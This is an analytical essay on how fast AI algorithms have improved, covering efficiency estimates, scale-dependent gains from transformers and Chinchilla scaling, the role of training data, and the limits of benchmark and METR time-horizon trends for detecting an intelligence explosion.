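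A few estimates of post-training gains exist. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual techniques usually had the same effect as 5 to 30 times more training compute, and Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models brought a gain of about tenfold on science and mathematics tests. Converting these individual gains into a yearly rate would require knowing how often such techniques are invented. Anthropic gave a rate of threefold a year in its safety policy, but called it informal and didn't explain it. Multiplying this by Ho and colleagues' threefold for pre-training gives ninefold, close to Epoch AI's overall guess. The agreement is weak evidence at most, since Epoch AI didn't derive its guess this way and doubts that Anthropic's number was meant seriously.

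Leaving out post-training can also make the estimate too high. If a study measures the finished model's ability but counts only pre-training compute, it attributes gains from the additional compute to better algorithms. Distillation creates a similar error when the study counts the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train its teacher.

Finally, developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at real work. A later model may then appear to match an earlier one with much less compute, when it does so only on the test. This makes Epoch AI's author only slightly more sceptical of high estimates, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

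### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

AI companies know how much compute they use, so their statements could answer part of this question. In a December 4, 2026 article on measuring capabilities, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to the article, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people often overestimate the compute behind its models (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

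According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. A reply to that post points out that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The disclosure therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what the best models needed.

If outsiders overestimate the compute of recent models by more than that of older ones, they will underestimate algorithmic progress. Suppose they estimate that a 2026 model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train when it took 10<sup>26</sup>, and compare it with a 2024 model whose compute they know. Because the models are two years apart, their estimate of the yearly gain will be too low by a factor of √3, so a true gain of tenfold a year will look like about sixfold. It is unclear how much this affects the estimates in the table, because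 those rest on models from 2025 or earlier.

Kaplan's statement also fits quite different yearly rates. Algorithms contribute more than half of the growth in effective compute whenever efficiency rises faster than training compute. Efficiency would have to grow more than 4.5-fold a year at a company whose training compute grew 4.5-fold, but only more than twofold at one whose training compute doubled. Kaplan gave neither rate, so the statement is weaker evidence for any particular row of the table than for the claim that algorithms have recently mattered more than compute at one leading company.

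Rates measured up to 2025 may already be out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pre-training losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

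A larger training run also lowers the loss, so this doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. A fairly ordinary explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and much more compute at about the same time. If so, some of the algorithmic progress seen in the 2026 models took place in 2024 and 2025. Separating the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute would require knowing how much compute was used for each model.

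### What holds across the whole range

Algorithms have improved quickly on almost any reading of this evidence. Even at twofold a year, near the bottom of most of the intervals, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in a decade. At 1.3-fold a year, hardware performance per dollar rises only 14-fold in the same time. The estimates also come from different kinds of data, including text prediction, image recognition, time horizons and prices, so a single bad dataset can't explain why nearly all of them are at least twofold. Whitfill's correction is the main reason for doubt, but it would have to apply almost in full to overturn the conclusion.

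It is much harder to say whether progress sped up before 2026. The estimates are threefold for 2012–2023 and 16-fold for 2023–2025, but they come from different methods, and only the later one includes any post-training. Their intervals, 1.5-fold to 64-fold and 2-fold to 200-fold, overlap almost entirely. An acceleration is plausible, given how much companies have gained from reinforcement learning, but these two estimates can't establish it.

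We also can't tell from the evidence whether the recent rate is nearer threefold or tenfold a year. Suppose AGI arrives in 2027, and efficiency grew threefold a year from 2012 to 2022 and then at a rate within Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year. The last five years then contribute between 1.5 and 8.5 orders of magnitude, which brings the total since 2012 to between 6.3 and 13.3. If another 11 orders of magnitude come after AGI, the share before it is between 36% and 55%. Uncertainty about past progress alone can therefore change whether most algorithmic progress happens before AGI.

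## Did the gains come from new ideas, better data or more computing power?

GPT-2 came out in early 2019, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If algorithms improved tenfold a year in between, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs look fairly similar. Both models are transformers, and DeepSeek-V3 adds a mixture of experts, a newer way of encoding word order, and a newer form of attention, the operation that relates each word to the others.

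An estimate of tenfold a year may be too high for that period. At threefold a year, the difference is about 700-fold, which is still far more than researchers find when they test design changes one at a time. The rest could have come from better training data, or from changes whose benefits grew as companies spent more on compute. An AGI confined to existing chips could keep inventing designs and might be able to improve its data, but it couldn't increase its compute a thousandfold.

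### Improvements that grow with scale

When ability is plotted against training compute on a logarithmic scale, an improvement that always halves the compute needed to reach a given ability shifts the whole curve left by the same distance. A developer can therefore measure the gain in a small experiment and expect the same gain in a huge training run. A scale-dependent innovation makes the curve steeper instead, so the gap between the old and new curves may be tiny for small training runs but wide for large ones.

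Steven Byrnes gives a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose a transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 models, and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025 models. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute for the next seven years. A study that uses LSTMs as its baseline will report a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over those years, even though nobody has improved an algorithm.

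Gundlach and colleagues looked for such effects by training old and new designs side by side. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and swapped single components for older versions. The two largest gains, each about 1.9-fold, came from moving a step that keeps the network's signals in a stable range and from a better method of adjusting the parameters. Most other changes did much less. When the team swapped in four old components at once, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one, again far less than the separate results implied. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T.

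The comparison with LSTMs came out differently. The team trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 11 million, in runs of between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations. At about 10<sup>15</sup> operations the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> it was 26 times as efficient. A rough curve through those two points is:

transformer's advantage ≈ 26 × (C / (3 × 10<sup>16</sup>))<sup>0.42</sup>

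Here C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6, so at 10<sup>23</sup> operations the advantage would be about 14,000-fold.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training data. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results in the range that the earlier paper tested, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the newer one is nearly ten times as efficient at 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, their estimate of frontier compute in 2025. Byrnes thinks the mistake probably lasted so long because it made little difference until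 training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, relative to an LSTM. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 846 and Chinchilla scaling for a factor of nearly 10. Together, they make up 91% of the gain when it is measured in orders of magnitude.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

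The extrapolation to 10<sup>23</sup> operations spans five orders of magnitude for transformers and more than six for LSTMs, whose runs stopped below 10<sup>17</sup>. Over that range, small errors in the slope greatly change the result. If the transformer's advantage only doubled with each further order of magnitude, it would be about 2,400-fold at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a sixth of the figure above. Epoch AI also points out that an advantage that grows with scale in small runs could level off in large ones. Checking the extrapolation would require training an enormous LSTM, which no company has a commercial reason to do.

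The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard setting that randomly disables parts of the network during training, improved one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Similar adjustments might narrow the gap with transformers at larger scales.

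Still, the basic pattern is probably real. Gundlach and colleagues cite 2021 speech experiments by Droppo and Elibol, which also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. Gundlach and colleagues may even understate how much gains depend on scale. They treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

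### The case for data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the recent gains came from data. Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3 have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's was a larger collection that included vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

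The example doesn't isolate data quality, because training on a larger collection also takes more compute. "Better" here means closer to the tasks that people care about and test. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures. But AI companies evidently think targeted data is worth paying for. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers.

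Millidge admits that the argument rests more on experience in the field than on detailed evidence, and suggests training old and new designs on old and new data, with equal compute, to see which makes the difference. Patel and Han later ran a similar test. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, moving from a 2019 text collection to a 2025 one had the same effect as using 12 times more compute. Moving from GPT-2's training recipe to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, was equivalent to 3.7 times more. Data therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Changing both together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two separate results.

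The result depends on what counts as ability. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored much lower on them than models trained on the older collection of web pages used to train GPT-2. A programming test might well have reversed the order.

The result could also change with scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen training text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think compute savings are the wrong measure of much of the work on model design, because that work mainly made very large training runs possible. Without it, long runs on thousands of chips tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Their experiment also leaves out some of the strongest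 data techniques, including artificially generated text and material written by paid experts, so it is hard to say whether data's share of the gains would be larger or smaller at the frontier.

### Two measures of progress

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a fixed body of text. A company that replaces forum posts with mathematics problems in its training data may get a much more useful model that predicts that text no better, so their method would miss most of the gains Millidge describes. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues found.

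A theory that explains only improvements in text prediction seems to leave out around half of recent progress in reasoning models that anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared these models using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Among models that predicted text equally well before post-training, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Some of that rise will have come from extra compute in post-training rather than better methods or data.

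Byrnes tries to account for everything at once and divides progress in language models into five kinds:

- Changes to the learning algorithm have brought perhaps tenfold since 2018, on top of the transformer itself, or about 30% a year.
- Methods for handling long texts were probably very important, but Byrnes doesn't put a number on them.
- Engineering for particular hardware might save 20-fold over a careless first version. It has a ceiling, because no chip can do more than 100% of the work it was built for.
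- Better data includes the work of paid experts and distillation from larger models.
- Reasoning, learning from human feedback and the ability to handle images gave models new abilities, and are hard to express as a saving in compute.

This is inconsistent with fast, steady exponential improvement in the learning algorithm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic gains were about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and usage falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then rewrite the software to get back to 60%, a 1.5-fold improvement. A forecaster who assumes 60% use of the new chips and also counts the 1.5-fold gain as algorithmic progress has counted it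 twice.

Byrnes has never trained a large language model and wrote the post quickly, while Amodei has seen a frontier company's results. The tenfold figure relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so it does not independently support their work. The fourfold rate was a guess about 2025, and Amodei's team had estimated only 1.68-fold a year in 2020, so the seven-year total may be unfair to Amodei. Byrnes replies that even a slower start would imply at least 3,000-fold, which still seems far too much.

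The comparison between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 gives some support to Byrnes. Both are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs explains none of the difference. The other gains that Gundlach and colleagues report are nearly tenfold from Chinchilla scaling, twofold from mixture of experts and 1.33-fold from smaller changes, or about 27-fold altogether. If the total gain was a million-fold (tenfold a year), data, post-training and everything else must account for another 37,000-fold. If it was 700-fold (threefold a year), they must account for only about 27-fold, which is much closer to the 12-fold that Patel and Han found for data. Even using 20-fold for mixture of experts, a million-fold gain would leave almost 4,000-fold to explain. Threefold a year therefore fits the known gains much better than tenfold for this period, though post-training may have raised the rate since.

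### What could AGI repeat on the same chips?

If past algorithms improved efficiency only because training runs kept growing, the historical rate of progress overstates what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed amount of hardware. Forethought uses figures from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how large the overstatement might be. With compute held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 shrinks to 155-fold, and the time efficiency takes to double rises from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, and without it progress at constant compute would look very slow.

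According to Patel and Han, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different collections and keeping what works. This doesn't require the largest training run to grow. But filtering a fixed amount of human writing can bring only limited gains, and collecting expert demonstrations takes time and money. Millidge doubts that paying experts to cover every skill would suddenly lead to superintelligence. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

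Scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Each new level of compute may open up algorithms that were useless or impossible to notice at lower levels. Forethought suggests that if AGI arrives when training runs use 10<sup>32</sup> operations, AI researchers might find many improvements that are out of reach at 10<sup>27</sup>. The past rate of progress at constant compute would then be a poor guide to the future rate, which could be faster or slower. This is a reasonable argument for being less certain, but nobody knows whether those algorithms exist.

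Scale-dependence also complicates the split between progress before and after AGI, because the size of past gains depends on the compute used to measure them. Suppose that 11 orders of magnitude of progress remain. The gains from 2017 to 2025 come to 2.2 orders of magnitude at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or 17% of the total, and 4.3 at 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or 28%. The transformer's lead over the LSTM would presumably be even larger at the scale of an AGI. Scale-dependence can therefore raise the share of progress that comes before AGI while making past progress a worse guide to how fast AGI could find the rest.

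### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection in principle but argues that its effect is probably small. All the numbers in the argument are invented for illustration.

Suppose mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain in a small training run and a 4-fold gain in a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company discovers it while its runs are small, scales up a thousandfold, and then records a 4-fold gain from the discovery. During a software intelligence explosion the company couldn't scale up like this, so its gain would be closer to 1.1-fold. Anyone who used the 4-fold figure to estimate r, the returns to research, would get too high a value and might wrongly predict an explosion.

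But companies probably don't wait for a thousandfold increase in compute before they measure progress. Davidson imagines a company that trains its best model of 2025 with 10<sup>25</sup> operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. To measure the gain, it uses the scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms to work out how much compute they would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10<sup>26</sup>, the gain is 10<sup>26</sup> / (3 × 10<sup>25</sup>), or about 3.3-fold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside companies come from calculations like this.

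This figure is still slightly too high for this purpose, because the new algorithms had three times as much compute as the old ones. Davidson's correction is to train the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and then estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match that smaller model. If they would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 depended on the extra compute.

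Frequent measurement helps because each comparison uses a recent baseline. Once both the old and new algorithms include the transformer, its growing lead over the LSTM no longer counts as new progress. Some error remains. If compute tripled every year, the curve from Gundlach and colleagues implies that yearly measurement would inflate the apparent gain from an innovation as scale-dependent as the transformer by a factor of about 1.6. If the company measured every three months, the factor would be 1.12. This is tiny compared with the inflation over a decade, and it would affect only the newest innovations.

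### How far the reply succeeds

Davidson's method would remove most of the inflation that comes from comparing today's models with LSTMs, but some error would remain. If correcting it lowered the yearly gain from, say, 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, the gain in orders of magnitude would fall by about a quarter. A cut of that size to Forethought's median r of 1.2 would give 0.9, below the threshold of 1 at which progress accelerates. Because the 3.3 and 2.5 are made-up numbers, this doesn't show that r is below 1, but it does show that a modest correction could matter when r is so close to the threshold.

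The reply also applies only to measurements made the way Davidson describes. Public estimates covering a decade of models can include a good deal of growth in scale-dependent advantage, so a forecaster who takes r from them still has the original problem.

Measuring at the older scale also doesn't show how researchers found the algorithms. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the most valuable innovations take large amounts of compute to discover and test, because they can look useless or even harmful in small experiments. An algorithm that works well with 2025 compute might still have taken 2026 compute to find. Davidson had earlier objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson answers that "small" experiments at leading companies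 now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than almost anyone had a few years ago.

Two public comparisons suggest that recent algorithms bring large gains even at the compute scales of older models. One compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train. It is close to the measurement Davidson proposes, except that the models are five years apart instead of one, and it gave a gain of twofold to fivefold a year. The comparison is crude because it relies on a single test, and gpt-oss-20b may owe some of its ability to training on the output of larger models.

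The other comparison comes from Magic, a company that trains models with far fewer chips than the largest developers. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading downloadable model, with about 50 times fewer operations. The training run used around half as much compute as GPT-3's and cost about $0.5 million. Because GPT-3 was far weaker, much of the progress since 2020 must be achievable without larger training runs. Magic's result also counts against the strongest version of Josephson's argument, because the company didn't need a huge stock of chips, though it could build on ideas that richer companies had already tested. Neither comparison separates the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

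AI companies hold the evidence that would settle how much Davidson's correction matters, as Davidson and James Tillman discuss in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). OpenAI took a step toward making it public by publishing its pre-training losses, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) praised OpenAI's disclosure and thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration. But a curve of losses over time doesn't show how the same algorithms perform with different amounts of compute, and it leaves out reinforcement learning.

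Access to company data may not be enough to settle the question. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain. Davidson asks only for the performance of this year's algorithms at last year's compute, alongside last year's scaling curve. A company that tests new methods in small runs before large ones probably has much of this data already.

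## What can a straight line on a logarithmic chart tell us?

Outsiders can't see that data, so most of them judge the pace of AI from public test results plotted against release dates. The best-known chart of this kind shows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, which means the doubling time is roughly constant. In an intelligence explosion, doubling times would keep shrinking, so a straight line doesn't show one in progress, even though a steep line can look like it does.

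### Constant and shrinking doubling times

A quantity that starts at x<sub>0</sub> and doubles every T months reaches this level after t months:

x = x<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/T</sup>

If the doubling time T is four months, the quantity grows eightfold in one year, 64-fold in two and 512-fold in three. It eventually passes every finite level, but it never becomes infinite.

Now suppose that each doubling takes a fixed fraction k of the time of the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

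T + kT + k<sup>2</sup>T + … = T / (1 − k)

With T at four months and k at 0.9, the total is 40 months. The first ten doublings take 26 months, the next ten take 9, and the ten after that take about 3. With a constant doubling time of four months, 40 months would contain only ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold.

Forethought's median estimate of the returns to research implies a k close to 0.9. If r is 1.2, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 1.78 times as much research effort as the last. Doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, so in the simplest version of the feedback loop, each doubling takes 1.78 / 2, or 0.89, times as long as the last.

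No real process follows this formula to the limit. In the example, the 29th doubling would take less than a week and the 47th less than a day. But researchers, human or artificial, have to train models and run experiments before they know whether an idea works. If no doubling could take less than a month, growth would become exponential again after 14 doublings, around month 31. The improvements could also run out. With six orders of magnitude left, the bottom of Forethought's range, the process would end after 20 doublings, in month 35. In practice, k would probably rise before then, as the remaining ideas became harder to find.

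Doubling times can keep shrinking without adding up to a finite total. If successive doublings took 4, 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 months and so on, growth would be faster than exponential, but the total time would still increase without bound.

These cases are hard to tell apart early on. Five doublings take 20 months at a constant rate, 18 months if k is 0.95 and 16 months if k is 0.9. That is a spread of four months, even though the constant-rate process never reaches a limit and the other two reach theirs at 80 and 40 months. A chart with a handful of important models a year, each measured imprecisely, could easily fail to distinguish them.

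### A common scale for different tests

Any claim about doubling times also depends on what the vertical axis measures. A single test covers too narrow a range of ability to show a long trend, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins many tests together. It gives each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

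The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is how quickly scores rise with ability around that point, and it is steep if all the questions are about equally hard.

Models that have taken several tests let us compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 40% on an easy test, model C scores 70% on a hard one, and model B scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the curve puts B 2.6 units above A and C 2.2 units above B, so C is 4.8 units above A. The paper does this for 179 models and 38 tests at once, using 1,324 scores.

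The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, but the ability of the best models still rises in a roughly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The trend is more informative because the method didn't assume it.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. The paper sets the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, and sets the unit by fixing that test's slope at 1. GPT-4 then scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI's published index stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which would put GPT-4 at about 125. GPT-5's score is therefore 66% higher than GPT-4's on one version and 20% higher on the other, so neither percentage is meaningful. The relative sizes of gaps between scores are meaningful, because they are the same on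 both versions. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on each.

Even those gaps depend on the choice of σ. A different S-shaped curve might fit the same scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others, which could slightly bend a straight trend. The method also assumes that ability is a single number, but companies specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a test of fixing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. If test designers start writing more coding tests, the index will favour models that are good at coding, and progress may appear to speed up.

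### The same progress on three scales

The Rosetta Stone paper also converts ability into time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. Its fitted formula, with the horizon in minutes, is:

time horizon = e<sup>3.69C − 4.58</sup>

This lets us follow one steady improvement on three scales. The table starts at GPT-4's ability and adds 0.55 units a year. The last column is for an invented test with a difficulty of 2.70 and a slope of 4.

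| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 1% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 3.80 | 210 hours | 99% |

Ability rises in a straight line. The time horizon grows 7.6-fold every year, doubling about every four months, so on an ordinary axis it would curve upward more and more steeply. The percentage of correct answers rises slowly, jumps and then levels off, as if AI had made a breakthrough and then stalled.

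All three columns describe the same models, so whether progress is accelerating depends partly on which column we treat as "ability". Hours seem a poor choice. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. If ability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the increase was 1.3 doublings, which is fast but much easier to believe.

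Equal distances on the logarithmic scale may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would get through the first range quickly, so its time horizon would seem to accelerate and then slow down.

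Percentage scores are most misleading near the bottom and top of a test's range. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Rosetta Stone paper, published that December, ranked it among the most difficult tests, but warned that it had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones because so few models had done well on them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Later models can add at most 2.4 percentage points, so a chart of Tier 4 scores will be nearly flat from now on, whether or not AI keeps getting better at mathematics.

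### METR's time horizons

Time horizons have no such ceiling in principle, because there can always be a longer task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation measures a task's length by having skilled professionals attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR then runs each AI model six times per task and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success at different task lengths. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

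A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can also be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

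METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months since 2024. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026, it had fallen to about 110 days (3.6 months), and public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from March 2025, they would have reached only about seven hours by then.

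METR changed its tasks because they were becoming too easy for the models. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others (METR, 2026). The larger set was soon nearly saturated too. Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 very long software tasks at least some of the time, according to Cotra, and the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR began labeling any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks as unreliable.

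The November 2026 report therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the line from March 2025. If the new tasks are harder for AI than older ones of the same length, the figure understates progress since then.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves a line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

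An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, typical participants would have taken longer on those tasks than METR measured, and horizons have been doubling faster than the chart shows.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suspects an error in the opposite direction. Naam compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on AI's performance in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. The comparison converts scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons,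 and errors in that conversion could explain some of the gap.

### Has the line bent?

A fall in the doubling time from seven months to under four looks like a takeoff, in which doubling times keep shrinking. It could also be a single shift from one straight line to a steeper one, in which case the doubling time may no longer be falling.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, fitting each to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures: Epoch AI's capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for models without extended reasoning. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted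 nearly as well, including some that keep bending upwards, so these data can't rule out continuing acceleration.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the speed-up may be much weaker in other areas.

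The Rosetta Stone paper finds a similar step. In April 2024, a little before the first reasoning models, progress on its scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But its method for finding such breaks is prone to false positives. When the researchers tried it on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

A trend can also bend upwards when none of its parts are accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved towards tenfold, even if each company's own rate stayed the same. A chart of the best model at each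 date can similarly bend when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

There is still a reasonable argument that time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially. Todd writes that once an AI can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks, many people expect it to manage one of several months as well. A commenter replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can finish a two-week feature alone is still years from being ready to direct a huge project. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a particular date. The shorter doubling times since then strengthen the case for acceleration, but a step in 2024 still explains much of the evidence.

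### Why gains on several tests don't multiply

When a model improves on several tests at once, multiplying the gains together overstates its progress, because the tests are all measuring the same improvement. Suppose that in one year a model goes from 10% to 50% on three tests like the one in the table. Its odds of answering correctly rise from 1:9 to 1:1 on each test, a ninefold gain. Multiplying the three gains gives 729, but on the common scale the model has gained 0.55 units, the same as if researchers had given it only one of the tests.

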